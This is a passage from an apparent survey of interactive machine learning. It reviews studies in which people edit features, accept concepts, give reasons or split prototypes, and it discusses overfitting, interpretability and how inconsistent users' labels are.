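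Results in the other conditions were mixed. Editing slightly improved the models of film reviews but worsened those of tweets and emails. It lowered the scores of logistic regressions and had no clear effect on the other two kinds of model. It helped models whose settings very strongly favoured simplicity, but these were too simple to perform well with or without editing. In a pilot with only five training texts, editing raised the models' scores, but they were still not much better than guessing.

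The simulated users knew less than real ones would. For example, SentiWordNet rates "Oscar" as neutral, although it is a strong compliment in a film review. The problem is worse for spam, because emotional strength is a poor guide to whether a word indicates spam, and Wu and colleagues describe no other measure of prior knowledge for that task. The harm to the email models is therefore weak evidence of what a person who knows about spam would do. This weakness does not affect the runs in which users judged features only by score. Wu and colleagues note that these runs partly reproduce an older result by Reunanen, who found that automatic feature selection can also overfit when it repeatedly selects for a higher validation score.

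### Avoiding double use of data

A person who sees the model's results before giving advice may be repeating what the model has already learned. *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction* (Daee, Peltola and colleagues, 2017) calls this double use of data. Suppose a model has estimated from its training examples that the phrase "buy this" is useful for predicting a product's rating. A user sees this estimate, finds it plausible and agrees. If the model treats that agreement as independent evidence, it counts the same training examples twice and becomes too confident.

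One solution is to hide the model's estimates, but users may need them to give useful advice. Daee and colleagues instead try to infer what the user knew before seeing the estimate. Their model is a linear regression that predicts a rating from the words in a review. It assumes that many words have a weight of exactly zero, and calculates the probability that each word is relevant, meaning that its weight is not zero. The user sees this probability and answers with their own.

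The correction assumes that the user combines the estimate with their own knowledge according to Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability in the light of new evidence. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds of the user's answer = odds of the model's estimate × strength of the user's own evidence

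The system has both the user's answer and the model's estimate, so it can divide the odds of the answer by the odds of the estimate to find the strength of the user's own evidence. It then updates the model with only that evidence. For "buy this", the model's estimate was 0.70, and participants who saw it gave an average answer of 0.77. The odds are 2.33 and 3.35, so the participants' own evidence multiplies the odds by only 1.4. A user who left the estimate at 0.70 would have a multiplier of 1, meaning they had added no evidence.

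The table below applies the calculation separately to three keywords from the study, as if one person had given the average answer. The "without correction" column shows the result if the learner treats the answer itself as new evidence.

| Keyword | Model's estimate | User's answer | Strength of user's evidence | Result without correction | Result with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "buy this" | 0.70 | 0.77 | 1.4 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
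| "heavy" | 0.20 | 0.36 | 2.3 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| "recommend" | 0.16 | 0.74 | 14.9 | 0.35 | 0.74 |

Without the correction, the model would become more confident about "buy this" than the user was. The error for "heavy" is worse. The user thought the model had underestimated the word and raised its probability to 0.36, but because 0.36 is below 0.5, the learner would treat it as evidence against the word and lower the probability to 0.12. For "recommend", the learner would give too little weight to a strong disagreement.

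Daee and colleagues tested the method on Amazon reviews of kitchen products, with 500 reviews for training and 4,649 for testing. They asked 48 university students and researchers to each rate the relevance of 70 keywords using sliders, and excluded three who had skipped most of the questions or finished implausibly fast. The sliders started at zero for 23 of the remaining participants and at the model's estimates for the other 22. The table shows the average squared difference between predicted and actual star ratings, so lower is better.

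| Starting position of sliders | No advice | Advice used as given | Advice after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.835 | 1.749 | – |
| Model's estimate | 1.835 | 1.744 | 1.705 |

Using the data twice made the advice less helpful, but the model still predicted better with the uncorrected advice than with none. Correcting for the double use increased the improvement from 0.091 to 0.130 and lowered the error for all 22 people who had seen the estimates. Measured in stars, the typical error fell from about 1.35 with no advice to 1.31 with corrected advice.

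The correction may remove too much. Participants whose sliders started at zero had not seen the model's estimates, but their answers still had a correlation of 0.33 with them. Some agreement is natural, because people and training data can both be right about a word. Among participants who saw the estimates, the correlation was 0.46, and the correction reduced it to about zero. A participant who ignored the slider's starting position and independently chose the same number would appear to have contributed nothing. Daee and colleagues acknowledge that people do not always reason according to Bayes' theorem, and that an initial number can pull answers towards it.

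They also tested only one round of advice. Wu and colleagues' participants made 56 decisions in a row, each after seeing a new pair of scores, and correcting for that would require a model of how people respond to a changing F1 score. Wu and colleagues mention another safeguard, the reusable holdout, which limits how much repeated checks can reveal about the examples in a development set. They also recommend treating users' choices as soft constraints or noisy observations, so that one mistaken removal would matter less.

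### What Wu and colleagues did not test

Deleting single words from a model is a narrow use of human knowledge. A participant could remove at most 56 of the 6,460 features, or less than 1 percent. The system deleted only the exact feature on the screen, so if someone removed "awful", phrases such as "awful film" could stay in the model and have much the same effect. The 56 features were also those with the highest information gain, so a person might expect few of them to be useless.

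Participants in Wu and colleagues' study had no way to say which class a word indicated, although that information provided much of the benefit in Das and colleagues' tests of word labels. They also could not give a reason specific to one review, so the results do not show whether local rules such as those in argument-based learning would help or harm a model. Wu and colleagues call their study a baseline and warn against using it to judge interactive machine learning in general. Participants saw no explanation of how the model worked and had no personal stake in whether it succeeded.

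Wu and colleagues also did not ask anyone to remove a feature known to be misleading, as LIME's developers did with authors' names. Removing the names raised accuracy on web pages but lowered it on messages from the original newsgroups. Wu and colleagues drew their test reviews from the same collection as the training reviews. A test of that kind in the LIME experiment would have shown only the loss in accuracy.

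### Evidence since 2019

No one appears to have repeated the study with new participants. The closest later experiments differ in what people changed or what the researchers measured. In *EXMOS*, a 2024 study by Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues, 70 healthcare workers edited a model that predicts diabetes from eight measurements, such as glucose level and age. They could drop measurements, exclude patients whose values fell outside a chosen range, or accept automatic corrections to the data. The researchers asked them to raise the model's accuracy as far as they could in 15 minutes and to finish with their best version. The most successful group saw explanations of both the model and the data, and 16 of its 18 members raised the accuracy.

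However, the accuracy on the screen was the test accuracy. Bhattacharya and colleagues asked people to maximise it, which turned the test set into a development set. They report no results on further patients. With several attempts each, many people could have raised the score by luck alone.

*Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert, 2025) used the same kind of task to compare editing by hand with choosing from automatic corrections. Among 74 healthcare experts, 84 percent of those who edited by hand raised the accuracy, compared with 67 percent of those who used the automatic corrections. Both groups retrained their models about equally often, so the number of attempts does not explain the difference. But editing by hand offered many more possible versions to try, and the study again describes no final test on fresh data.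 Some of the gains may still be real, because the dataset contains many suspicious zero values that a nurse or doctor could recognise as errors. Bhattacharya and colleagues warn that giving experts direct control over training data can lead to overfitting.

Wu has since worked on a tool meant to avoid the problem. *Orbit* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface for designing recommendation systems that shows individual examples next to measures of overall performance. Users adjust broad objectives, such as how much weight to give to clicks or purchases, rather than single features. The paper reports that twelve industry practitioners explored more designs and made better-informed decisions with the interface. However, designing recommendation systems is too different from deleting words for the study to show whether the original result would hold.

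Wu and colleagues also suggested that people might contribute more by creating new kinds of features than by deleting existing ones. The *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026), on a benchmark for cooperation between people and AI in data science, includes supporting accounts. Several participants built new features by comparing patients' vital signs with medically normal ranges, and one team that attempted 17 challenges found that features based on knowledge of the field consistently beat unguided automation. Some participants also chose their final models on grounds other than the highest validation score, a practice that Wu and colleagues' results would support. However, these are participants' own reports, and nobody ran the same projects without the human contributions for comparison.

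## Do the models become easier to understand and closer to what users mean?

People also give a model advice for reasons other than accuracy. A psychiatrist may accept some loss of accuracy to get a model that works with conditions such as anxiety and insomnia instead of hundreds of billing codes. Researchers can ask her which model she prefers, or test whether she understands a model by asking her to predict its answers, but neither shows whether the model's version of "anxiety" picks out the patients she would call anxious. To check that, researchers need an independent record of what she means by the word, which they usually have to write themselves.

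### Building a concept from accepted features

*Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback* (Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2020) presents a method for tables with hundreds of columns, such as medical records in which each column counts how often a diagnosis, drug or procedure appears. The model first identifies which of a few concepts apply to a patient, then uses only those concepts to make its prediction.

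A matrix A of zeros and ones defines the concepts. Each row is a feature, each column is a concept, and an entry of 1 means that the feature belongs to the concept. A small part of such a matrix might look like this.

| Code in the patient's record | Anxiety | Insomnia |
|---|---|---|
| Generalised anxiety | 1 | 0 |
| Lorazepam | 1 | 0 |
| Other insomnia | 0 | 1 |

To decide whether concept j applies, the model adds up the patient's counts for all the features that belong to it:

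concept j is present if Σᵢ Aᵢⱼ xᵢ ≥ 1

Here xᵢ is the number of times feature i appears in the record. A concept is present if any feature assigned to it appears at least once, so a patient with one lorazepam prescription and no other codes counts as anxious. A logistic regression then predicts the outcome from the concepts that are present. Anyone can read the whole model as a few lists of features with one weight per list.

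The user first names one feature, called the seed, for each concept. Lage and Doshi-Velez expect clinicians to find this easy, whereas listing every relevant drug and diagnosis is hard. The algorithm therefore proposes further features one at a time, and the user answers yes or no. If the user says yes, the algorithm changes a zero in the matrix to a one and refits the logistic regression; otherwise, the concept's definition stays the same.

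The algorithm uses two scores to choose which feature to propose. The first is the accuracy the model would have if the user accepted the feature. The second estimates how likely the user is to accept it, assuming that people give similar answers about features that tend to occur in the same records. The algorithm measures this similarity with the Jaccard index, which for yes-or-no features is the number of records containing both features divided by the number containing at least one. If 60 patients have taken lorazepam or clonazepam and 30 of them have taken both, the similarity is 0.5. If the user accepts clonazepam as a sign of anxiety, the algorithm is then more likely to propose lorazepam. It takes the 5 percent of untried features with the highest accuracy scores and proposes the one it estimates the user is most likely to accept.

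The psychiatric example shows why the user makes the final decision about what a concept includes. Suppose the seed for anxiety is "generalised anxiety" and the task is to predict a patient's later treatment. Adding "other insomnia" to the concept might improve the predictions, because sleeplessness and anxiety can have similar effects on the outcome. But insomnia is a different condition, so the user rejects it. An algorithm that optimised only for accuracy would add the code, and a reader who saw a large weight on "anxiety" would misjudge which patients that weight covered.

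Relying only on the second score causes a different problem when a concept covers groups of patients who have few codes in common, such as people with type 1 and type 2 diabetes. An algorithm that looked only for features similar to the seed could find one group and miss the other. Lage and Doshi-Velez built an artificial dataset of 10,000 cases with both problems. After four proposals per concept, the combined method correctly judged whether a concept was present 99.4 percent of the time, compared with 97.8 percent for the first score alone and 89.2 percent for the second alone.

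### Results with a simulated user

In the main experiments, a program answered the questions in place of a person. It accepted proposed features that were on Lage's list for the concept and rejected all others. A psychiatrist advised on the lists for the medical concepts. One dataset contained word counts from reviews of 7,496 restaurants, and the task was to tell well-rated restaurants from badly rated ones using the concepts of service, ambiance and food texture. The other contained the records of 9,802 patients with depression, and the task was to predict whether a doctor would prescribe an antipsychotic within a year of the first antidepressant. Both datasets had equal numbers of each outcome, so guessing would be right half the time.

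Two of the comparison methods also learn concepts from a user. In one, the user labels whole records by whether a concept applies. The other is a topic model, which groups words that occur together, and the user steers it by accepting or rejecting characteristic words. Each method that used feedback received ten answers per concept, and the results are averages over 25 sets of seeds.

| Method | Restaurant ratings | Restaurant concepts | Prescriptions | Patient concepts |
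|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted features | 78.0% | 70.7% | 60.6% | 77.8% |
| Labels on whole records | 75.3% | 61.2% | 58.1% | 59.8% |
| Topic model | 81.1% | 59.6% | 61.1% | 64.8% |
| Logistic regression on a few raw features | 69.6% | – | 58.8% | – |
| Random forest | 93.5% | – | 67.0% | – |

The concept columns show how often each method agreed with the handwritten lists about whether a concept was present. Accepted features did best on both datasets, by about 10 and 13 points. The test suits this method, though, because its questions were about membership in the same lists the researchers used for scoring. The simulated user also never hesitated or made a mistake.

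The remaining errors were all missed concepts. Every feature in a learned definition came from the correct list, so any concept the model found was also present according to that list. The model missed concepts in about 29 percent of its judgments on restaurants. A user who checked the definitions would find nothing wrong with the features included, but might not realize how many were missing.

Completing the lists might not have improved the predictions. Lage and Doshi-Velez simulated a user who added listed words to the restaurant concepts at random, and the resulting models never reached 78 percent accuracy, however many words they contained. Apparently, some words that belong to a concept make it worse at predicting ratings. The algorithm avoids proposing these words, which makes the model more accurate but leaves the user's concept incomplete.

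Interpretability also meant lower accuracy. The random forest was more accurate than the concept model by over 15 points on restaurants and 6 on patients. The concept model did beat the logistic regression in the table, but that regression was limited to about as many features as there were concepts. *Human-in-the-Loop Learning of Interpretable and Intuitive Representations*, an undated paper on a version of the same method, let logistic regression use more raw features. In that paper's tests, logistic regression predicted prescriptions correctly for 64.1 percent of patients, compared with 60.4 percent for the concept model.

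### One psychiatrist's answers

The undated paper also describes a session in which a practising psychiatrist used the method to define insomnia, anxiety and overweight. The psychiatrist found most decisions "almost instantaneous because it fits a mental model". For example, after the psychiatrist accepted clonazepam, the system suggested lorazepam, a related drug. It also made irrelevant suggestions, such as a skin-colour disorder for insomnia, but the psychiatrist found these tolerable.

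Other features were harder to judge because they were related to the concept but not clearly part of it. The psychiatrist's examples were group psychotherapy for the concept of anxiety, and type 2 diabetes for the concept of overweight. The finished model's definition of overweight includes two codes for type 2 diabetes, a diabetes drug and a blood glucose test. A slim patient with several diabetes codes would therefore count as overweight.

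This happens because the question the user answers differs from the rule the model applies. Many doctors would agree that diabetes is associated with being overweight, but fewer would agree that a diabetes code is enough to call someone overweight. The model treats a yes to the first as a yes to the second. Lage and Doshi-Velez acknowledge that a user may accept a feature that makes the definition match what they mean less well, and leave open how often this happens.

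The final layer of the psychiatrist's model is easy to read, with weights of 0.704 for insomnia, 0.589 for anxiety and −0.231 for overweight. Because it is a logistic regression and e^0.704 is about 2.0, the model gives a patient with insomnia about twice the odds of an antipsychotic prescription that it gives an otherwise identical patient without insomnia. But readers can be misled about overweight patients unless they also check which codes the model counts as "overweight". The session involved one expert and no comparison with another method, so it shows that the questions can be answered but not that the resulting model is better understood.

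### Explaining one prediction with a doctor's concepts

*Interpretable Local Concept-based Explanation with Human Feedback to Predict All-cause Mortality* (Elshawi and Al-Mallah, 2022) adapted the method to explain an existing model. A random forest makes the predictions, and the paper's system, CLEF, builds a small concept model around each patient whose prediction needs explaining. CLEF draws 1,000 patients from the training data, labels them with the forest's predictions, and gives more weight to those who resemble the patient in question. It then builds each concept from a seed and seven yes-or-no questions. A proposal has to make the small model agree more closely with the forest, whereas in Lage and Doshi-Velez's method it had to make the model more accurate.

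The explanation is either a logistic regression or a decision tree no more than four questions deep. CLEF also looks for the smallest change in the concepts that would reverse the prediction. In one example, the tree puts a patient at high risk of death because of hypertension, obesity and abnormal blood fats, but would put the same patient at low risk without the abnormal blood fats.

Elshawi and Al-Mallah tested CLEF on data from 34,212 people who had taken treadmill stress tests in Detroit between 1991 and 2009. Al-Mallah listed the features for five concepts, and a program again simulated the doctor. CLEF's concepts matched the lists 98 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for concepts learned from labelled patients. Much of this success probably comes from the small size of the task. The data had only 43 attributes, and a seed and seven accepted proposals could cover the entire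 list for four of the five concepts.

The rules in CLEF's explanations gave the same prediction as the random forest for 87 to 88 percent of the sampled patients. This measures how well CLEF imitates the forest, so repeating one of the forest's mistakes counts as a match.

Elshawi and Al-Mallah also ran a small test with people. They altered the data so that diabetes, diabetes medication and insulin appeared to protect patients from death, then trained one forest on the altered data and another on the original. The forest trained on the altered data scored 93 percent on its own test data, compared with 90 percent for the other, so the bias could not be detected from accuracy. They asked 30 postgraduate students to find the bias using charts of either five concepts or nine separate features. Of the 25 who gave valid responses, all found it with the concepts and 80 percent found it with the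 separate features.

This is evidence about understanding, since the students had to notice what the model was doing. However, the article gives no statistical test, and it describes the comparison display as coming from logistic regression in one place and from the labelled-patient method in another. The students also had fewer charts to inspect when they used concepts, which may have helped as much as the concepts did. The planted error contradicted common knowledge about diabetes, so the result is weak evidence about whether students would notice errors that look reasonable.

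### Rules that fit the labels but not the law

*Argument Based Machine Learning Applied to Law* (Možina, Žabkar and colleagues, 2006) reports the experiment with a fictional welfare benefit mentioned earlier. The experiment is unusual because the researchers knew the exact rules behind the labels, although the people who ran the learning algorithm did not know them in advance. The data were 2,400 artificial claims from pensioners who wanted help with the cost of visiting a husband or wife in hospital. Half met all six conditions for the benefit. Each claim had 12 relevant attributes and 52 irrelevant ones.

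The rule learner reached 99 percent accuracy on both the training and test cases using only the labels. The table compares its rules with the intended ones, before and after an expert gave reasons for seven claims.

| Condition for the benefit | Learned from labels alone | After seven reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Aged at least 60 for women, 65 for men | Refuse at 59 or under | Unchanged |
| Contributions in four of the last five years | Refuse if one particular pair of years is missing | Refuse if either of two pairs, or any of three sets of three years, is missing |
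| Married to the patient | Correct | Correct |
| Not absent from the UK | Correct | Correct |
| Capital of no more than 3,000 | Cut-off at 2,900 | Unchanged |
| Hospital within a distance of 750 for in-patients, beyond it for out-patients | Missing | Both parts found, with a cut-off at 735 |

The first set of rules also excluded anyone over 89, although no such age limit exists. The false limit disappeared when the expert explained a claim in which an in-patient's hospital was too far away.

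Accuracy was so high because refused applicants usually failed several conditions. For each condition, Možina and colleagues designed about 200 claims to fail it and chose at random whether those claims met the other five. If each of those five had an even chance of being met, only one claim in 32 would fail the designed condition alone. That is about six of the 2,400 claims for each condition, so a learner could miss a condition completely and lose only about a quarter of a percentage point of accuracy.

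The seven reasons brought the rules closer to the law and raised test accuracy to 99.8 percent, or one mistake in 720. But the rules for contributions were still mostly wrong. There are ten ways to miss exactly two years out of five, and only two lead to refusal under the final rules. Someone who missed one of the other eight pairs of years and met every other condition would receive the benefit unlawfully.

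Part of this problem came from a reason that was accurate but more specific than the law required. The first claim the system asked about had three missing years, and the expert named all three. ABCN2 therefore had to keep all three in its rule, although any two would have justified the refusal. The rule format also made the condition harder to learn, because a learner that can only list combinations needs ten rules to express "at least four out of five". Možina and colleagues point out that adding one column with the number of years paid would make the condition easy to learn.

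The rules also left out the applicant's sex. Men qualify at a later age than women, but every man aged 60 to 64 in the training data failed some other condition, so the algorithm could label them all correctly without using sex. As with the employee table, no case in the data revealed the omission, so nothing prompted the system to ask about it.

Reasons improved accuracy more when the labels contained errors. Možina and colleagues replaced some of the training labels with random answers but kept the labels of the seven explained claims correct. With 20 percent replaced, the rules learned with reasons classified 92.0 percent of the clean test cases correctly, compared with 88.7 percent without reasons. With 40 percent replaced, the figures were 85.0 and 83.3 percent. They consider this important for real benefit systems, where officials often decide claims wrongly.

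### Why a plausible rule can mislead

Every rule in the welfare experiment is short enough to understand at a glance, including the one that refuses people over 89. An expert would probably reject that rule immediately. The rule that refuses people with three particular years missing is more dangerous because everyone it refuses should be refused. A reader could easily conclude that missing two years is acceptable, which is false, but nothing in the rule's wording shows this.

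People can also misread a rule by assuming that the opposite outcome follows when its condition isn't met. "If capital is over 2,900, refuse" does not mean that everyone with less capital qualifies, although people often imply this when they state a condition in conversation. When there are several rules, the reader has to check all of them to know what happens to one applicant.

Researchers often measure a rule's interpretability by its length. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2020) questioned this in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-Based Models*, which defines plausibility roughly as how likely a user is to accept a rule as an explanation. In a crowdsourcing study with about 3,000 judgments, they found no strong preference for shorter rules and, in some subject areas, a weak preference for longer ones.

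They relate this to known errors in human judgment, including the conjunction fallacy. In Tversky and Kahneman's classic demonstration, people who read about a politically active woman tend to think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The extra detail fits the description of the woman, so it makes the option seem more probable. Similarly, a credit rule that mentions a regular job, a positive account and long residence may convince a reader more than a rule about the job alone, even if the added conditions came from a handful of cases and reflect no real pattern.

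A user's approval is therefore weak evidence that a rule is right. An expert is likely to find a rule more plausible when it includes a reason they gave, but ABCN2 may have added an irrelevant condition to the rule. A rule that seems implausible can also reflect a real pattern in the data. Elshawi and Al-Mallah recall a well-known model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who had asthma. The pattern was real because hospitals gave those patients special care, but a doctor who used it to send them home would put them in danger. The rule was easy to catch because doctors found it absurd. They would have had little reason to look for the same kind of error if it had matched their expectations.

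### Splitting a prototype that mixes two things

The problem is different for image classifiers because their features are pixels, and people don't have opinions about single pixels. Some classifiers learn prototypes, which are visual patterns such as a type of wing. They explain a decision by showing which patterns they found, with small patches from other photographs as examples. A prototype confuses people when its patches show different things, such as the heads of some birds and the wings of others.

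*Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) lets users split such prototypes. The user sorts a prototype's patches into "Concept A", "Concept B" and "Something Else". The system then copies the part of the network that detects the prototype and trains the original on the patches in A and the copy on those in B. It also trains both to ignore patches that belong to other prototypes. The rest of the network stays fixed during this training. Afterwards, the system adjusts the weights that connect the two prototypes to the classes.

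The study had 54 participants, recruited through the online platform Prolific, with 18 each for photographs of birds, cars and pets. Each person saw the ten prototypes that an algorithm rated most mixed, split those they agreed were mixed, and then said whether the results were more consistent than before.

| Photographs | Prototypes judged mixed | Splits judged more consistent | Agreement between users on sorting | Average time |
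|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 91.7% | 88.3% | 89% | 6 min 9 s |
| Cars | 86.1% | 84.2% | 87% | 9 min 45 s |
| Pets | 70.6% | 80.4% | 50% | 7 min 58 s |

Most users thought the splits had worked, and the whole task took them less than ten minutes. These judgments measure preference, and the study didn't ask anyone to predict how the classifier would respond to a new photograph. Users may also have expected an improvement because they had just sorted the patches themselves and knew which prototypes were new. The study had no group that judged splits made by someone else or at random. On pets, users agreed about the sorting only half the time. Michalski and colleagues suspect that those prototypes mixed more than two things, but people may also divide the same patches differently, which the next section discusses.

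The bird dataset provides some more objective evidence because it records where each body part is. Splitting prototypes raised their purity, the share of a prototype's patches that show its most common body part, from 0.84 to 0.90, while the classifier's accuracy stayed at 84.3 percent. The algorithm chose the groups for these splits without any users, but the high agreement between users and the algorithm on birds (92 percent) suggests that users' own splits might also produce purer prototypes. On artificial pictures of birds, accuracy fell as the number of splits grew, so users may not be able to keep splitting without losing accuracy.

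### Do visible, editable concepts help people decide?

A model that shows its concepts might also help people make their own decisions. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested this with 705 people, far more than any other study in this section. A concept bottleneck model has the same two layers as Lage and Doshi-Velez's model, but it usually learns to detect the concepts from labelled examples, without a readable list of features. A user can see, for instance, that the model found no striped chest on a bird, and can switch that concept on to update the prediction.

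In the first study, 363 participants decided whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, with concepts such as "time pressure" and "reply request". In the second, 342 participants told two species of sparrow apart using visible features such as a white throat. Each person judged ten items without feedback, eight of which the model classified correctly. Bogani and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of four kinds of support.

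| Support from the model | Emails classified correctly | Sparrows classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

Anyone who always followed the model would have scored 80 percent. With emails, people did better with any of the three kinds of support than with none, and the differences between the three were not significant. With sparrows, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people without support, but neither did significantly better than the group that saw only the model's answer. Of the emails that the model got wrong, people who could see the concepts but not edit them judged 68 percent correctly, compared with 55 percent for people who saw only the answer (p = 0.047).

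Participants were more likely to edit concepts that the model had detected wrongly than those it had detected correctly. With sparrows, they changed 33 percent of the wrong ones and 5 percent of the correct ones. The gap was smaller with emails, at 22 and 9 percent, probably because people disagree more about whether a message conveys time pressure than about whether a bird has a striped chest. Editing was associated with better decisions only for sparrows, where participants were right 88 percent of the time when they had edited something and 79 percent when they had not.

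About a third of the people who could edit never did. When Bogani and colleagues left them out of the sparrow study, accuracy in the editing group rose to 86 percent, just significantly better than in the group that saw only the answer (p = 0.049). This comparison is less reliable than the original because removing the least active people from only one group undoes the comparability that random assignment provides. Bogani and colleagues accept that the people who edited may have been more motivated, but they doubt that this explains the whole improvement, because leaving out people who never edited made no difference with emails.

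People may have made better decisions without understanding the model, because a list of relevant features can also remind someone what to look for in the picture. The study did not ask participants to predict the model's answers. The researchers, not the participants, chose the six concepts for each task from existing datasets. A participant who thought of "time pressure" differently could change its value for one email but not its definition, so the model would evaluate the next email as before.

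## How inconsistent are users' concepts, and what does that do to a model?

When Michalski and colleagues asked people to sort patches from photographs of pets, the users agreed with one another only half the time. There are several kinds of inconsistency, some of which are not mistakes. An extended version of the selection panel that Dix and colleagues describe can illustrate five of these kinds.

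| Kind of inconsistency | What happens on the panel | Could one fixed policy explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Different reasons for different cases | It accepts one candidate for a PhD and many publications, and another for long industrial experience and large grants | Yes, if either pair is enough |
| Reasons that clash on one case | It accepts people "because publications are many" and rejects people "because there is no teaching", then meets someone who fits both | Only if the panel decides which reason wins |
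| A changing concept | After 50 applications, it starts to expect teaching experience | Not for the whole period |
| Disagreement between people | One member cares about publications and another about teaching | One policy for each member |
| Slips | A tired member clicks "accept" instead of "reject" | Yes, apart from the mistaken click |

These are easy to confuse because the learner receives much the same input each time, namely similar candidates with different labels or different reasons.

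### Two good reasons for the same answer

The panel's reasons for its two appointments are consistent with a single policy of accepting anyone who has either pair of qualities. Some models still can't learn this policy, for example when the panel also rejects two people who each have one quality from each pair.

| Candidate | PhD | Many publications | Long industrial experience | Large grants | Decision |
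|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | no | no | accept |
| B | no | no | yes | yes | accept |
| C | yes | no | yes | no | reject |
| D | no | yes | no | yes | reject |

A logistic regression accepts candidates whose weighted total is above a threshold. A and B together have each quality exactly once, and so do C and D, so the two pairs have the same combined total whatever the weights are. The model therefore can't put both A and B above the threshold and both C and D below it. The best fit to these four decisions gives each candidate a 50 percent chance of being accepted.

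ID3 has trouble too. A question about any single quality puts one accepted and one rejected person on each side, so none of the four questions lowers the entropy. A tree could sort all four people correctly by asking about the PhD first, but ID3 scores that question no higher than the others. It would choose an irrelevant column if that column happened to separate the candidates slightly better.

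Argument-based learning works well for this policy. ABCN2 would start one rule from the reason for A and another from the reason for B, and both rules can be correct at once. The reasons are especially useful here because they contain combinations of qualities, and each quality looks uninformative on its own.

Using the same reasons as hard constraints at the top of a tree creates the same problem of small groups as with the credit applicants. Questions about all four qualities could divide 100 candidates into 16 groups of about six. If the reason for a third appointment added two more qualities, there could be 64 groups, with an average of fewer than two people in each.

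### Reasons that clash on one candidate

The explanations "accept because publications are many" and "reject because there is no teaching" conflict only when someone has many publications and no teaching. If the learner must obey both as general rules, no model can satisfy them, because it would have to both accept and reject that person.

If the panel meant its reasons to apply only locally, ABCN2 could narrow the first rule to people with many publications and some teaching. But suppose the panel accepts a candidate with no teaching because of her publications, then rejects an equally well-published candidate because he has no teaching. To fit both decisions, a learner needs a column in which the two differ, and it may use their home towns or the months in which they applied. This creates a tiny region around each candidate that satisfies the constraint but is useless for judging the next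 applicant. If the two candidates match in every column, no model that gives one answer per input can classify both correctly.

Conflicting soft constraints tend to cancel out rather than fail outright, because the learner can violate them and take a penalty. Suppose one member of the panel says industrial experience points to acceptance and another says it points to rejection. In Druck and colleagues' method, classes that share a feature split its expected proportion equally, so with only two classes the target becomes 50 percent each. Training would then penalise a model that accepted 80 percent of people with industrial experience (a divergence of about 0.22), even if the panel also accepted 80 percent of them.

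Ross and colleagues' masks can cancel in a different way. Their method has to turn the reason "because of publications" into a mask that penalises the model for using the other columns, including teaching. If a second member explains the same decision by teaching, that member's mask covers publications. Together, the two masks penalise the model for using both publications and teaching. Anyone inspecting the finished model would see weak preferences or none, and no sign that two people had held strong ones.

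### The highest agreement a model can reach

Conflicting labels also limit how often any model can agree with the user. Suppose a user accepts 60 and rejects 40 of 100 candidates whose features are identical. A deterministic model using those features always gives the same answer to the same input, so it must either accept all 100 or reject all 100. It can therefore agree with at most 60 of the user's decisions, by accepting every candidate.

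Randomizing the model's decisions does not improve agreement. A model that accepts each candidate with probability *p* matches an average of 60*p* + 40(1 − *p*) of the user's decisions, which is highest when *p* is 1. Matching the user's 60 percent acceptance rate would lower the average from 60 to 52.

To find the ceiling for a whole table, we can group the cases with identical features and count the more common answer in each group:

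highest possible agreement = Σ max(accepted, rejected) / number of cases

If the user had judged 1,000 candidates and treated the other 900 consistently, the ceiling would be 96 percent.

The ceiling depends on the features as well as the user. Suppose someone adds a column for teaching to the table of 100 candidates, and the user accepted 55 of the 60 who had taught and only 5 of the 40 who hadn't. A model can now agree with 55 + 35 = 90 decisions, so much of the apparent inconsistency came from a missing column. But enough extra columns would make every candidate unique and raise the ceiling to 100 percent without the user becoming any more consistent.

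A model that matches 60 of a user's 100 decisions can be nearly useless or almost exactly what the user wants, depending on why the labels conflict.

| Source of the conflict | How 60 acceptances and 40 rejections could arise | What a model that accepts everyone gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Different reasons | The 60 had large grants, which the table doesn't record | It accepts 40 people who lacked the grants |
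| Clashing reasons | All 100 had many publications and no teaching, and the panel wavered | It hides the fact that the panel had no settled answer |
| Changing concept | The panel accepted the first 60 and rejected the next 40 | Probably every future decision about such people |
| Disagreement | One member accepted 60 people and another rejected 40 | All of the second member's decisions |
| Slips | The panel meant to accept everyone but misclicked 40 times, which is unlikely | Nothing, because it disagrees only with the mistakes |

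The model also adapts slowly when the concept has changed. If it predicts the majority label among all the labels so far, the panel would have to reject another 21 such candidates before the model's answer changed.

### Asking the same question again

Real cases seldom have identical features, so researchers measure a person's inconsistency by showing them the same case more than once. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants had to weigh a short list of features, much as a selection panel does, though they weren't training a classifier interactively. The researchers recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, and asked them to make 60 choices in each of ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, with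 the order of the patients and features varied to make the repetition harder to notice.

In the larger study, participants gave their own more common answer about 99 percent of the time on pairs where nearly everyone chose the same patient, and 86 to 88 percent of the time on the three controversial pairs. A deterministic model can't match participants' answers more often than this, because the best it can do is always give each person's usual answer. Consistency varied widely between individuals, with a standard deviation of about 14 points on the controversial pairs.

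The contrast between easy and hard pairs suggests that slips explain little of the inconsistency. People who click the wrong button should do so on easy pairs too, yet answers to easy pairs changed only about 1 percent of the time. In the larger study, participants also had to confirm every choice and could go back to correct a mistake. They went back in fewer than 2 percent of trials, even for the controversial pairs. Tired or distracted people may still make more mistakes on hard questions, and a confirmation button catches only the slips that people notice.

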